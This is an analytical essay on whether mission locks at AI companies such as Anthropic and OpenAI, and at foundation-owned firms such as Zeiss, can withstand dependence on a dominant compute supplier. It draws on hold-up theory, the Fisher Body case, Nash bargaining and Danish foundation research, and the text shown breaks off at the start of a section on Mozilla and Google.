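# Can mission-locked ownership structures survive dependence on a single compute supplier?

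## What is a mission lock, and what would it mean for one to survive?

A mission lock is a legal arrangement that makes it hard for a company's investors or managers to drop its stated purpose. The idea is old. The German optics maker Zeiss passed to a foundation after its founder died in the nineteenth century, and its corporate constitution rules out a sale of the company, according to *Steward Ownership*, Impact Terms' guide for impact investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, also have mission locks.

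These arrangements settle who elects the directors, who can approve a sale and what the directors must take into account. A supplier can influence a company without any of these powers if the company cannot operate without what it sells. For example, Amazon and Google, which rent chips to Anthropic, owned nearly 30% of the company after its stock market listing in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Their class of share generally carries no vote, but this doesn't change their position as suppliers. Either could be Anthropic's dominant partner, meaning the one supplier or customer whose departure would do a company the most damage.

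### Votes and profits

An ordinary share combines a control right with a claim on profit. Its holder votes for the directors, who appoint and oversee the managers, and also receives dividends and part of the price if someone buys the company. Shareholders who would gain from dropping a purpose that reduces profit can therefore vote to drop it. Mission locks address this problem in different ways.

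A foundation-owned company is a business whose controlling votes belong to a nonprofit foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) call these owners industrial foundations, define them as autonomous nonprofits that own and control ordinary firms, and find them mostly in Northern Europe. Such a foundation has no owners or members, so nobody behind it has a personal claim to the dividends. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) treats the founder's decision as irreversible. It says the founder's finances are then separate from the foundation's, and the foundation may earn profits but may pay them out only for charity. Philea (2026), a European association of foundations, contrasts foundations with other long-term owners because heirs cannot split the holding among themselves and an election cannot change who is in charge. A foundation may well hold both the votes and the rights to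 the profit, but it can also keep the votes while others hold most of the equity. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's foundation has 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists what its directors must weigh: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. A PBC charter lets directors favor the mission but does much less to make them do so. Under the PBC form alone, shareholders still elect the directors and collect the profit, and a new majority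 can elect directors who strike the balance differently.

Other companies put a body above the board. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Organically Grown Company, an American organic produce business, moved to one in 2018. A special voting share, which lawyers often call a golden share, carries little or no claim on profits but decisive votes on certain matters. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas, 2023) describes an American version in which managers hold all the votes, investors hold all the claims on profit and an independent foundation holds a set of vetoes. Anthropic combines the two devices through a trust that holds a special class of share, which elects a majority of the board. A veto holder can only block actions such as a sale, so under pressure it matters whether the holder can also elect directors and replace those who stray.

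Sanders and Neitzel (2025) call a business steward-owned when the people who control it have no right to its profit, and they note that lawyers have built such businesses using company, foundation and trust law. Cools and Bueken (2025), in *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes*, caution against blindly trusting these structures, because founders have long used hybrid forms to lower taxes, entrench their own control or appeal to customers, sometimes while also sincerely believing in the purpose.

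### What a lock covers and what it leaves open

Most locks cover the same few decisions. The strongest protection is usually against a sale of the company. Zeiss's constitution forbids a sale, and in the model that Impact Terms describes, a golden share with 1% of the votes can veto one. The golden share can also veto changes to the structure, since a lock that a simple majority could repeal would protect little. Where a foundation or trust sits above the board, the lock also determines who chooses some or all of the directors. A PBC charter determines what directors may weigh against profit.

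Most of a dominant partner's dealings with a company fall outside that list. Supply contracts are the clearest example, since managers negotiate them, directors approve the large ones, and shareholders rarely vote on them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. Much of that is under take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave with little or no notice.

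A supplier can also raise its prices. Compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. At that volume, prices 25% higher would have added $1.4 billion to the quarter's costs, and provisions about votes would not have prevented the increase.

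Lenders also have a claim on a company, and it ranks ahead of any shareholder's. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are in this position. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

A mission lock also cannot oblige staff to stay. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He was reinstated four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return.

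### Why AI laboratories depend on a few suppliers

A frontier AI laboratory, one that builds the most capable models, needs compute to train new models and to run finished ones in response to users' requests, which is called inference. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A laboratory that cannot get enough compute has to train smaller models, serve fewer customers, or both. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its work depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

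OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon. Few suppliers operate at this scale. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These companies want much of it for their own products.

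However, Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers combined probably used less than half. So plenty of chips would exist for a laboratory that lost a supplier, but the same five companies own most of them, and other users already occupy many.

Those companies also have other relationships with the laboratories they supply. Anthropic writes in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). A cloud company that invests in a laboratory helps to pay for the computing power it then sells to that laboratory. *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) traces this circle for both Amazon and Google's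 parent, Alphabet. Cloud companies distribute the laboratory's models because businesses already buy software through their marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They also compete with the laboratory by selling models of their own. Anthropic has warned investors that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first, and could learn from what they see of its business.

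The lock may contribute to this pattern. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a study of the older form, notes that foundations may be reluctant to dilute their control, which makes outside equity harder to attract. An investor who gets no vote wants another reason to invest, and a supplier has one because part of its money returns as sales. When Anthropic went public, seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

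Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, start from the premise that dependence on scarce inputs creates power, and observe that one firm often plays several roles in the supply chain. If a mission-locked company's chip supplier also sells a competing product, for example, a dispute over that product can affect the chip contract.

### Three tests and two measurements

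Survival can mean three different things, and a lock can succeed in one sense while it fails in another.

Formal control survives if the foundation, trust or shareholder that held the decisive votes before the pressure began still holds them afterwards, with the same powers. Charters and filings are usually enough to establish this. It is the easiest test to pass, because a partner that already gets the decisions it wants has no reason to try to change the structure.

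**Does the company still follow its mission when that hurts the business?** To pass this test, the company has to keep doing what its purpose requires even when that loses it money or the partner's goodwill. A laboratory would pass if it judged a model unsafe and held it back while the cloud company that resells its models pressed for a release. Holding back a model that nobody wanted would not count. This test comes closest to the reason for having a lock, but it is the hardest to apply because it takes evidence of what the mission required, what the partner wanted and what the company did.

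**Does the company survive?** The company has to carry on as an independent business. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* describes foundation-owned companies as longer-lived than conventional ones, with steadier earnings and less debt, which is somewhat encouraging. That finding concerns foundation ownership in general, though, not firms with a dominant partner specifically. Founders may also tend to give foundations businesses that were already sturdy. Formal control can even outlast the business. In a licence-and-hire deal, a partner licenses a company's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the company. A veto over a sale therefore doesn't apply, and the trustees can go on electing directors after most of the staff have left.

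The more a company depended on one partner, the more severely its mission lock was tested. Two measurements capture most of that dependence. One is the dominant partner's share of the company's revenue or of an essential input. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and its largest compute supplier. Such figures can overstate dependence on a single partner. For example, the 44% of Anthropic's revenue that arrives through cloud marketplaces is spread across several clouds, and some of those customers would presumably buy from Anthropic directly if a marketplace dropped it.

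The other measurement is replacement time, meaning how long the company would need to replace what its dominant partner provides. A publisher that buys 90% of its paper from one mill is in little danger if another mill can deliver next week. Compute is a harder case, partly because nobody can stockpile it. A manufacturer can keep six months of a critical part in a warehouse, but a laboratory cannot save today's unused chip time for later.

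Anthropic's recent contracts suggest that new compute can arrive within months if an owner has spare chips, but takes years if data centres must be built. Anthropic signed its first agreement with SpaceX in May 2026 and was renting capacity from it by September, while other capacity it has reserved starts only between 2028 and 2031. Switching between types of chip also takes work. Anthropic says the software it uses to spread its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD took years of investment to build.

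### The limits of the evidence

Few companies have had both a mission lock and a dominant partner, and a comparison can use only those that courts, regulators, journalists or historians have documented. The cases are therefore not a random sample, and they over-represent open conflict because it produces lawsuits and news reports. They can show that a lock can hold or fail in a particular way, but not how likely it is to do so.

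Quiet concessions leave little trace. A manager who knows that the main supplier would object to a plan may never propose it, so there is no board minute, vote or dispute to find. If a company openly defies its dominant partner despite the harm to itself, that is good evidence that its mission still influences its decisions, but years of calm prove very little, because outsiders can't tell whether the company agreed with its partner or gave in.

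Public documents show only some of the commercial ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents for their map, but caution that such documents omit private deals. It is even harder to see what happens inside the governing bodies. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public".

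The cases also differ in age. Zeiss's foundation has existed for more than a century. OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so even a record without failures would cover very little time for either company.

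## How can a supplier with no vote change what a company does?

A supplier's influence over a customer depends on what each would lose if they parted. If the customer would lose most of its business and the supplier would lose one account among many, the customer has a reason to accept terms that its directors would otherwise refuse, whoever elected them. Exit leverage is the influence one side has because it can leave, or threaten to leave, and would lose less than the other. Economists have closely studied one form of it, the hold-up, in which one side makes an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the other side then reopens the terms.

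### Investments that are worth little elsewhere

The economist Oliver Williamson built much of his work on asset specificity, the degree to which an asset loses value when its owner has to use it with a different partner. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used a printing press to show how a partner can exploit that loss. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's $1,500 in running costs and the $4,000 he needs to recover the price of the machine. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim financial trouble and cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the owner will still earn more by accepting than by switching. He then loses almost $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, his only alternative would be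 to move the press and earn $1,000 a day after running costs, so he could lose up to $3,000.

The press owner can also pressure a publisher who can't quickly find another press, by inventing breakdowns or high maintenance costs and asking for more than $5,500. He can even threaten to breach the contract and remove the press, because the newspaper would lose money on missed editions long before a court could act. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally don't, because a book can be printed later and on a press anywhere in the country.

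An AI laboratory that serves customers around the clock resembles the newspaper. The cloud company's chips are more like oil tankers, which Klein and colleagues give as an example of an expensive asset that is not specific, since many shippers can use them. While demand for compute is strong, a cloud company that loses a laboratory can rent the chips to somebody else. If demand collapsed, the owner of a data centre built for one laboratory would depend on that laboratory, which is one reason suppliers ask for take-or-pay commitments.

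Contracts reduce these risks but always leave gaps. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the difficulty of listing every right over an asset in advance, and defines ownership as the purchase of the rights that the contract omits, which economists call residual control rights. A mission lock determines who holds these rights over the laboratory, but the cloud company holds them over the data centres. If the contract doesn't say which customer gets scarce new chips first, the cloud company decides, even if a trust elects all of the laboratory's directors.

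### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

For decades the standard example of a hold-up was the relationship between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%, and bought 60% of Fisher's shares. It bought the rest in 1926. Klein and colleagues argued that GM did so to escape a hold-up. Because the contract stopped GM from buying elsewhere, they argued, Fisher could charge too much and refuse to build its plants beside GM's. They wrote that GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924.

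Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, replied that no hold-up had occurred. He found that nearly all the plants Fisher added between 1922 and 1925 were close to GM's assembly plants. The companies had argued about who should pay for such plants, and GM paid for at least some. Coase also thought it ludicrous that the Fisher brothers would cheat GM while they held senior posts there. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also rejected the premise. They found no asset specificity in Fisher's production technology and saw trust in the working relationship. They argued that GM wanted better coordination, a secure supply of bodies and the brothers' talents as executives.

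Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924 and dated the hold-up to 1925. GM's production rose 42% that year and 48% the next, just as buyers were moving to closed cars. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies in Flint, beside the Buick plant. Fisher kept making them in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also supplied Chrysler, and it could add its 17.6% markup to the extra labor and transport costs. Body shortages forced GM to cut its production plans. Alfred Sloan, who ran GM at the time, later testified that buying the remaining Fisher shares was "a must".

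Ben Klein later changed the date of the hold-up again, to 1922, in an article quoted in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), a post by the economist Peter Klein. Coase had meanwhile returned to the subject and, according to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), essentially accused Ben Klein of making up the story to fit the theory.

Coase seems right that Fisher did not generally build in the wrong places, but the Flint dispute does seem to have been serious, as Klein argues, and Coase accepts that the companies disagreed about Flint. Fisher's motive is harder to establish. The contract had only three or four years left, and a large plant that suited only GM would have put Fisher at GM's mercy when it ended in 1929, so the refusal may have been self-protection as much as extortion. The theory doesn't depend on this case, but the case shows why we shouldn't assume that every quarrel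 between dependent companies is a hold-up. Coase also describes A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames that owned equipment specific to GM, its main customer, and kept good relations with it for decades under ordinary contracts.

Fisher Body had something close to a temporary control lock. For five years, until 1924, a voting trust held GM's 60% stake, and its four trustees, two from each side, all had to agree before they could vote the shares. GM could nominate only half the directors. When Fisher's board recommended GM's offer to the other shareholders in 1926, it reminded them that from 1929 GM would be free to make its own bodies or buy them from somebody else. GM could vote its shares by then, but the board's argument was about losing GM as a customer.

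### Dependence, exit and voice

Specific investments are only one source of dependence. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation answers to whoever controls the resources it needs. Under their theory, called resource dependence, a resource gives its holder more influence the more it matters, the more freely the holder can decide who gets it, and the fewer alternatives there are. All three conditions hold strongly for a laboratory's compute. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) reviewed how management scholars had used the theory and found some support for Pfeffer's own complaint that it had become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory explains well why a dependent company is open to influence, but it doesn't predict how much the company will concede.

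Pfeffer and Salancik also described how companies try to escape dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory*, a 2009 review of the field, organises the research around their five options: mergers, joint ventures and similar arrangements, appointments to the board, political action, and replacing executives. A mission lock can interfere with two of these ways to make a supplier more dependable, because it may prevent the company from merging with its supplier or offering it a board seat in return for better treatment.

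Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes between dissatisfied people who leave and those who stay and complain. Complaints carry more weight when the listener knows that the speaker could leave. A cloud company with non-voting shares has no formal voice at the shareholders' meeting, but the laboratory's chief executive will still listen to it.

Customers too can gain leverage by threatening to leave. In the nineteenth century, John D. Rockefeller got low rates from the railroads that carried his oil, and rebates on oil his competitors shipped. Klein and colleagues conjecture that he threatened to build a pipeline alongside the tracks. They add that only a dominant oil producer could have made this threat credible, because rivals could have squeezed a smaller pipeline owner in turn.

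### How large a concession can a supplier extract?

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining can be used to quantify this. Nash proposed that two bargainers will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, with each side's gain measured against what it would have without an agreement. If they can pay each other in money, they split the total gain equally.

Let L be what a laboratory would lose if it separated from its supplier, and S what the supplier would lose, both in millions of dollars relative to current terms. Let c be the concession the laboratory makes to keep the relationship going.

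- If they separate, the laboratory ends at −L and the supplier at −S.
- If they stay together, the laboratory ends at −c and the supplier at +c.
- Staying therefore gains the laboratory L − c and the supplier S + c.
- An equal split requires L − c = S + c, so c = (L − S)/2.

Suppose separation would leave the laboratory 60 worse off and the supplier 10 worse off. The concession is (60 − 10)/2 = 25. If they stay together, the laboratory ends 25 worse off and the supplier 25 better off, so each is 35 better off than if they had separated.

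Now suppose the laboratory has contracts with other suppliers, so it would lose only 15 without this one. The concession falls to (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5, even though the supplier's own position has not changed.

In the last case, the laboratory again has no alternatives, but the supplier can hire its staff after a split. If those people are worth 40 to the supplier, it gains 30 from separation instead of losing 10, so S is 10 − 40 = −30. The concession is (60 − (−30))/2 = 45.

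| Situation | L | S | Total gain from staying (L + S) | Concession (L − S)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 60 | 10 | 70 | 25 |
| Good alternatives | 15 | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |
| One supplier, which can hire the staff | 60 | −30 | 30 | 45 |

The last row probably understates the danger, because it keeps L at 60 even though losing staff would hurt the laboratory too. If losing them raised L by 20, the concession would rise to (80 + 30)/2 = 55.

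The calculation assumes an equal split. If the supplier takes a share b of the total gain, the concession becomes bL − (1 − b)S, so a supplier that could take 70% in the first situation would get 39 instead of 25. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory believes every threat. In the first situation the supplier would lose 10 by leaving, and a laboratory that doubted it would leave might concede nothing. Ken Binmore and other game theorists argued in the 1980s that an option to leave matters only if the party would really take it. On that view the concession is zero in the first two situations and 30 in the third, which is what the supplier could get by leaving.

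The model leaves out several other things. The two sides rarely know each other's losses, and a supplier that overestimates L may demand so much that the relationship ends. Reputation matters, since a cloud company that used its leverage against one laboratory would frighten others, and so does the law, because damages for breach of contract would raise S. The model also treats the laboratory as a single person, but in a real company the managers negotiate the concession, and it may harm the people the mission protects.

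### What the lock adds

A mission lock limits what a laboratory can concede. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can gain by limiting their own options. If a buyer can prove that he cannot pay more than a certain price, the seller must accept that price or lose the sale. If a laboratory can prove that it cannot drop its safety tests, the supplier must take any concession in money instead.

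Suppose the supplier wants the laboratory to release a model before the tests are finished. An early release would be worth 20 to the supplier and would cost the laboratory 5 in lost sales and repairs, while the public would carry most of the risk. In the first situation above, an unlocked laboratory would agree to the release and also pay the supplier 12.5 in money. Its total cost would be 17.5 instead of 25, and the supplier would gain 32.5 instead of 25. With a lock that prevents the early release, the laboratory would pay 25 in money. The tests would be finished, but each side would be 7.5 worse off, so the supplier, the managers and the investors would all benefit if the trustees gave way. Pressure on a lock can therefore come from inside the company as well as from the supplier.

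Schelling's argument applies only if the company really can't concede and the supplier knows it. An irrevocable ban on selling the company meets that condition, but a public benefit corporation's charter doesn't, because directors can weigh the company's public purpose against profit. A supplier that keeps pressing may therefore get the concession it wants.

Even a firm lock can fail to turn the supplier's demand into a demand for money, because the laboratory may be unable to pay. This does little harm while the supplier would lose by leaving, since it would then accept a small payment or none. But a supplier that could gain 30 by leaving and hiring the staff needs at least 30 to stay, and a laboratory with 20 in the bank can't keep it with cash alone. The directors would have to offer shares, debt or exclusive rights, or ask the trustees to loosen the lock. The lock is therefore most at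 risk when the laboratory is short of money.

The supplier may also want the mission change itself. Suppose a rival laboratory would release its model early, and switching to that laboratory would be worth 80 to the supplier. S becomes 10 − 80 = −70. The supplier then needs a payment of at least 70 to stay, but the company would do better to separate than pay more than 60, so no payment suits both. The lock holds and the mission survives for the moment, but the company loses its compute.

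Hiring can produce the same breakdown. If the staff and technology are worth more than 70 to the supplier, it will hire the staff, license the technology and leave. A ban on a sale doesn't prevent this, as Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff showed in 2024.

### Four channels of influence

Contracts are the most visible way a supplier can influence a company. Besides setting prices and delivery dates, they can include consent rights, which let one party block particular actions by the other, such as a merger or the use of a competing cloud. In Grossman and Hart's terms, a consent right transfers one specific control right without changing ownership, so a supplier could collect several without owning any shares. GM gave up a specific control right when it promised to buy its closed bodies only from Fisher. A consent right matters for a mission lock if it covers a decision on which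 the company's purpose depends, such as whom it may serve or when it may withdraw a product.

Financing tied to milestones works more gradually. An investor promises a large sum but pays each part only when the company reaches a target, as with some of the money promised to Anthropic. The directors can still choose to miss a target, but if next year's compute depends on the payment, delaying a release for safety reasons costs the company both sales and the instalment. A revenue target rewards a quick release, while a target for completed tests would discourage one.

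Ownership can do least to stop a supplier from hiring away staff, since no company owns its employees. Klein and colleagues use a peach orchard to show the power workers can have. The owner has already spent $300,000 on a crop worth $400,000. At harvest the pickers unionize and demand $390,000 instead of the usual $45,000. After paying them and spending $5,000 on transport, the owner would keep only $5,000, but without the pickers he would have nothing to sell. Employees with scarce skills have this power even without a partner's help, but their threat to leave is far more credible when a partner offers them all jobs, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's staff during the crisis of November 2023.

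Staff can also refuse to leave. Coase recounts that in 1918 GM tried to recruit the four younger Fisher brothers to run its closed-body business. Lawrence Fisher answered that they "couldn't split the Fisher brothers". GM had to negotiate with their company as a whole, and the terms it accepted the next year left the brothers in control for five years. A team loyal to the mission may protect a company in the same way, though a charter can't guarantee that loyalty.

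In anticipatory compliance, managers adjust before anyone asks, for example by softening a public statement. The supplier need not make a threat or even know what it has gained. Fear of dependence can also lead a company to protect itself. Klein and colleagues expect firms that worry about hold-up to make fewer specialised investments and to pay for standby facilities they would otherwise not need. Fisher's preference for Detroit, where it could also serve Chrysler, fits this pattern. A laboratory that pays to keep its software working on several kinds of chip is protecting itself in a similar way.

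### What studies of dependent companies have measured

Researchers can't easily observe concessions, but they can observe what happens to customers when a supplier fails. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) studied this using 41 major natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*. They identified customers from the reports of listed companies, which must disclose any buyer that accounts for more than 10% of sales. They compared customers whose supplier had its headquarters in a disaster area with other companies, leaving out customer-supplier pairs less than 300 miles apart so that the same disaster was unlikely to hit both.

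Sales growth at the affected customers fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, and their share prices fell by about 1%. For each dollar of sales that a supplier lost, its customers lost $2.40 in sales. The damage was significant only when the supplier made specialized inputs, which Barrot and Sauvagnat judged by whether its industry sold differentiated goods, how much it spent on research, and how many patents it held. These losses correspond roughly to L in the bargaining model. L would probably be much larger for a laboratory that lost its main source of compute, since the suppliers in the study provided only a small share of their customers' inputs.

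Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2025), in *Multisourcing and Supply Chain Disruptions*, repeated the exercise with 52 disasters and data up to 2017. Companies that bought the same kind of input from many suppliers suffered declines 55% to 70% smaller than companies that did not. They moved their purchases to unaffected suppliers, a shift that appeared about a year after the disaster. When a disaster hit nearly all of a company's inputs, sales growth fell by about 5 percentage points. The benefit of having several suppliers remained after the researchers controlled for bargaining power, in case large buyers were simply getting better treatment. A year is a long time for a laboratory racing its rivals to replace a supplier, and the study covered industries where suppliers make similar products.

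A supplier that competes with its customer adds a further risk. Boehm and Sonntag (2019), in *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure*, studied almost 900,000 business relationships, mostly involving large companies. A supply relationship was more likely to end when the supplier merged with one of the buyer's competitors than when it merged with an unrelated firm. Mergers that were only rumoured, or that were announced and then abandoned, had no such effect, so a common cause is a less likely explanation. The buyers' sales dropped temporarily, and the drop was larger for those without another supplier in the same industry. Cloud companies that develop their own models already compete with the AI companies they supply, so the conflict of interest exists without any merger.

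Owning shares in a trading partner may make the relationship steadier. Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, examined whether customers owned shares in their suppliers across more than 10,000 customer–supplier relationships. Customers were more likely to take a stake where complete contracts were hard to write or the supplier had trouble raising money elsewhere, and relationships with a stake lasted significantly longer. The more recent *Overlapping Ownership Along the Supply Chain* cites this as evidence that equity reduces conflict between partners.

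That reading is plausible, but partners may also buy shares in relationships they already expect to last. A relationship could also last because the weaker side can't leave without serious harm. With AI laboratories, moreover, the supplier owns shares in the customer. A stake gives a cloud company something to lose if the laboratory fails, which raises S and lowers the concession in the bargaining model. By the same logic, a partner that sells its shares becomes more dangerous to the laboratory even if the supply contract stays the same.

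The broadest evidence is *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013), a meta-analysis of many earlier studies. It supports the theory's main prediction that companies respond to dependence by forming ties with other organisations, from shared directors and alliances to full mergers. It also finds that when the United States adopted its Horizontal Merger Guidelines, companies moved away from mergers towards less regulated arrangements such as alliances and joint ventures. A mission lock that forbids a sale might similarly lead a dominant partner to seek influence through contracts, loans and recruitment instead of buying the company.

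## Have foundation-owned companies held to their missions when one partner dominated?

Foundation ownership has a longer record than most mission locks. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled its brewery since 1882. But long survival is weak evidence here if a company sells to thousands of customers and could replace any supplier. Four companies are closer to the question: Mozilla, which gets most of its revenue from Google; the optics maker Zeiss, whose chip business depends on one buyer; the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose foundation bought a critical supplier; and ZF Friedrichshafen, which sells parts to a small number of carmakers.

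### What foundation law protects

Thomsen (2026) knows of no country besides Denmark with a law specifically for foundations that own businesses, according to *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?*, a Danish-language research survey. A Danish foundation's board usually chooses its own successors. Only the state regulator can remove directors from outside, and only for gross violations (Hansmann and Thomsen 2018, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*). The regulator checks that a foundation obeys the law and its charter, but it can't overrule business decisions. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, the regulator must also approve changes to the charter and extraordinary decisions that could prevent the foundation from fulfilling its purpose. It would probably learn of a sale of the company, but probably not of a one-sided supply contract.

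Many Danish foundation charters make supporting the company the first purpose. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, must first secure the continuation and development of its companies, and only then gives to charity from the profits. Keeping the business alive is a large part of such a foundation's mission, so the second and third tests overlap. Its directors could accept harsh terms from a dominant partner and still truthfully say they were following the charter.

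German states supervise foundations and must approve their charters, which are then difficult to change. A foundation must preserve its capital and usually may not sell its shares in the company. Baden-Württemberg, the home state of Bosch, Zeiss and ZF, grants the charitable tax exemption only to foundations that stay out of running their companies. Bosch's charity therefore owns nearly all the equity without votes, and a separate body holds the voting power. Employees elect half of the supervisory board in German companies with more than 2,000 staff, which gives them a formal voice that most mission locks don't.

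American law has discouraged foundation ownership of companies since 1969. A private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that exceeds the limit pays a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, then 200% if it still hasn't sold. Congress worried that foundations would neglect charity for business and compete unfairly with companies that paid tax. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey is one of the few remaining examples. The limit doesn't apply to public charities, so the Mozilla Foundation can own all of its main company. American nonprofits that control businesses, including the OpenAI Foundation, have no specialised regulator like Denmark's and answer mainly to tax authorities and state attorneys general.

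### Do foundation-owned companies last longer?

The best evidence on survival comes from Denmark. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies. Allowing for companies that were still operating when the data ended, they estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving more than 40 years, against 10% for the others.

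Part of that gap comes from selection, because founders typically hand over a company decades after starting it, when the weakest have already failed. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. The foundation-owned companies were also larger, with 817 employees on average against 38 for the others, but the survival advantage held among large companies too. However, foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge into another business.

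Low debt may help such companies withstand a dominant partner. In the same study, shareholders' equity financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies, and a company with little debt can go longer without an important customer. According to Thomsen's survey, lenders also give listed foundation-owned companies better interest rates and ask them for less collateral. However, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* reports that Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, against 6.7% for other companies. Thomsen regards the difficulty of raising equity without losing control as the model's most important weakness. This may not matter to a company that can finance itself from profits, but one that needs a lot of outside capital loses much of the protection that low debt provides.

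The evidence on profitability is favourable but mixed. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) matched listed foundation-owned companies with family- and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. In its sample of 296 companies between 2001 and 2020, the 97 owned by foundations had higher returns on assets and higher market values relative to their assets. Some German studies have found lower returns on equity. Among 110 Danish foundation-owned companies, Hansmann and Thomsen found better results where the structure led the foundation's directors to judge the company as an independent owner would. One explanation is that managers find it harder to co-opt such a foundation board. If so, the board might also be more willing to question managers who concede too much to a partner.

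Some caution about this research is warranted because Thomsen took part in much of it, and he and Schröder acknowledge grants from Danish foundations, including the Carlsberg Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. They also publish unfavourable findings, such as the slower growth, but more replication by outsiders would be useful.

None of these studies sorts companies by how much they depend on one customer or supplier. Schröder and Thomsen adjusted for size, debt, fixed and intangible assets, sales growth and age, but not for dependence. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) comes closest to testing whether missions hold under pressure. It found that listed foundation-owned companies kept up their environmental and social activities during the financial crisis. That is encouraging, but unlike pressure from a dominant partner, a recession also hurts competitors, and nobody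 can end it in return for a concession. Evidence about dependence on one partner therefore has to come from individual companies.

### Mozilla and Google

The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. Its purpose is to protect the internet as a public resource open to everyone. Firefox is free, and most of its income comes from royalties paid by its default search engine, which earns money from advertisements when people search through the browser. Google has been the main source of these royalties for most of Mozilla's history, and it has had a competing browser, Chrome, since 2008.

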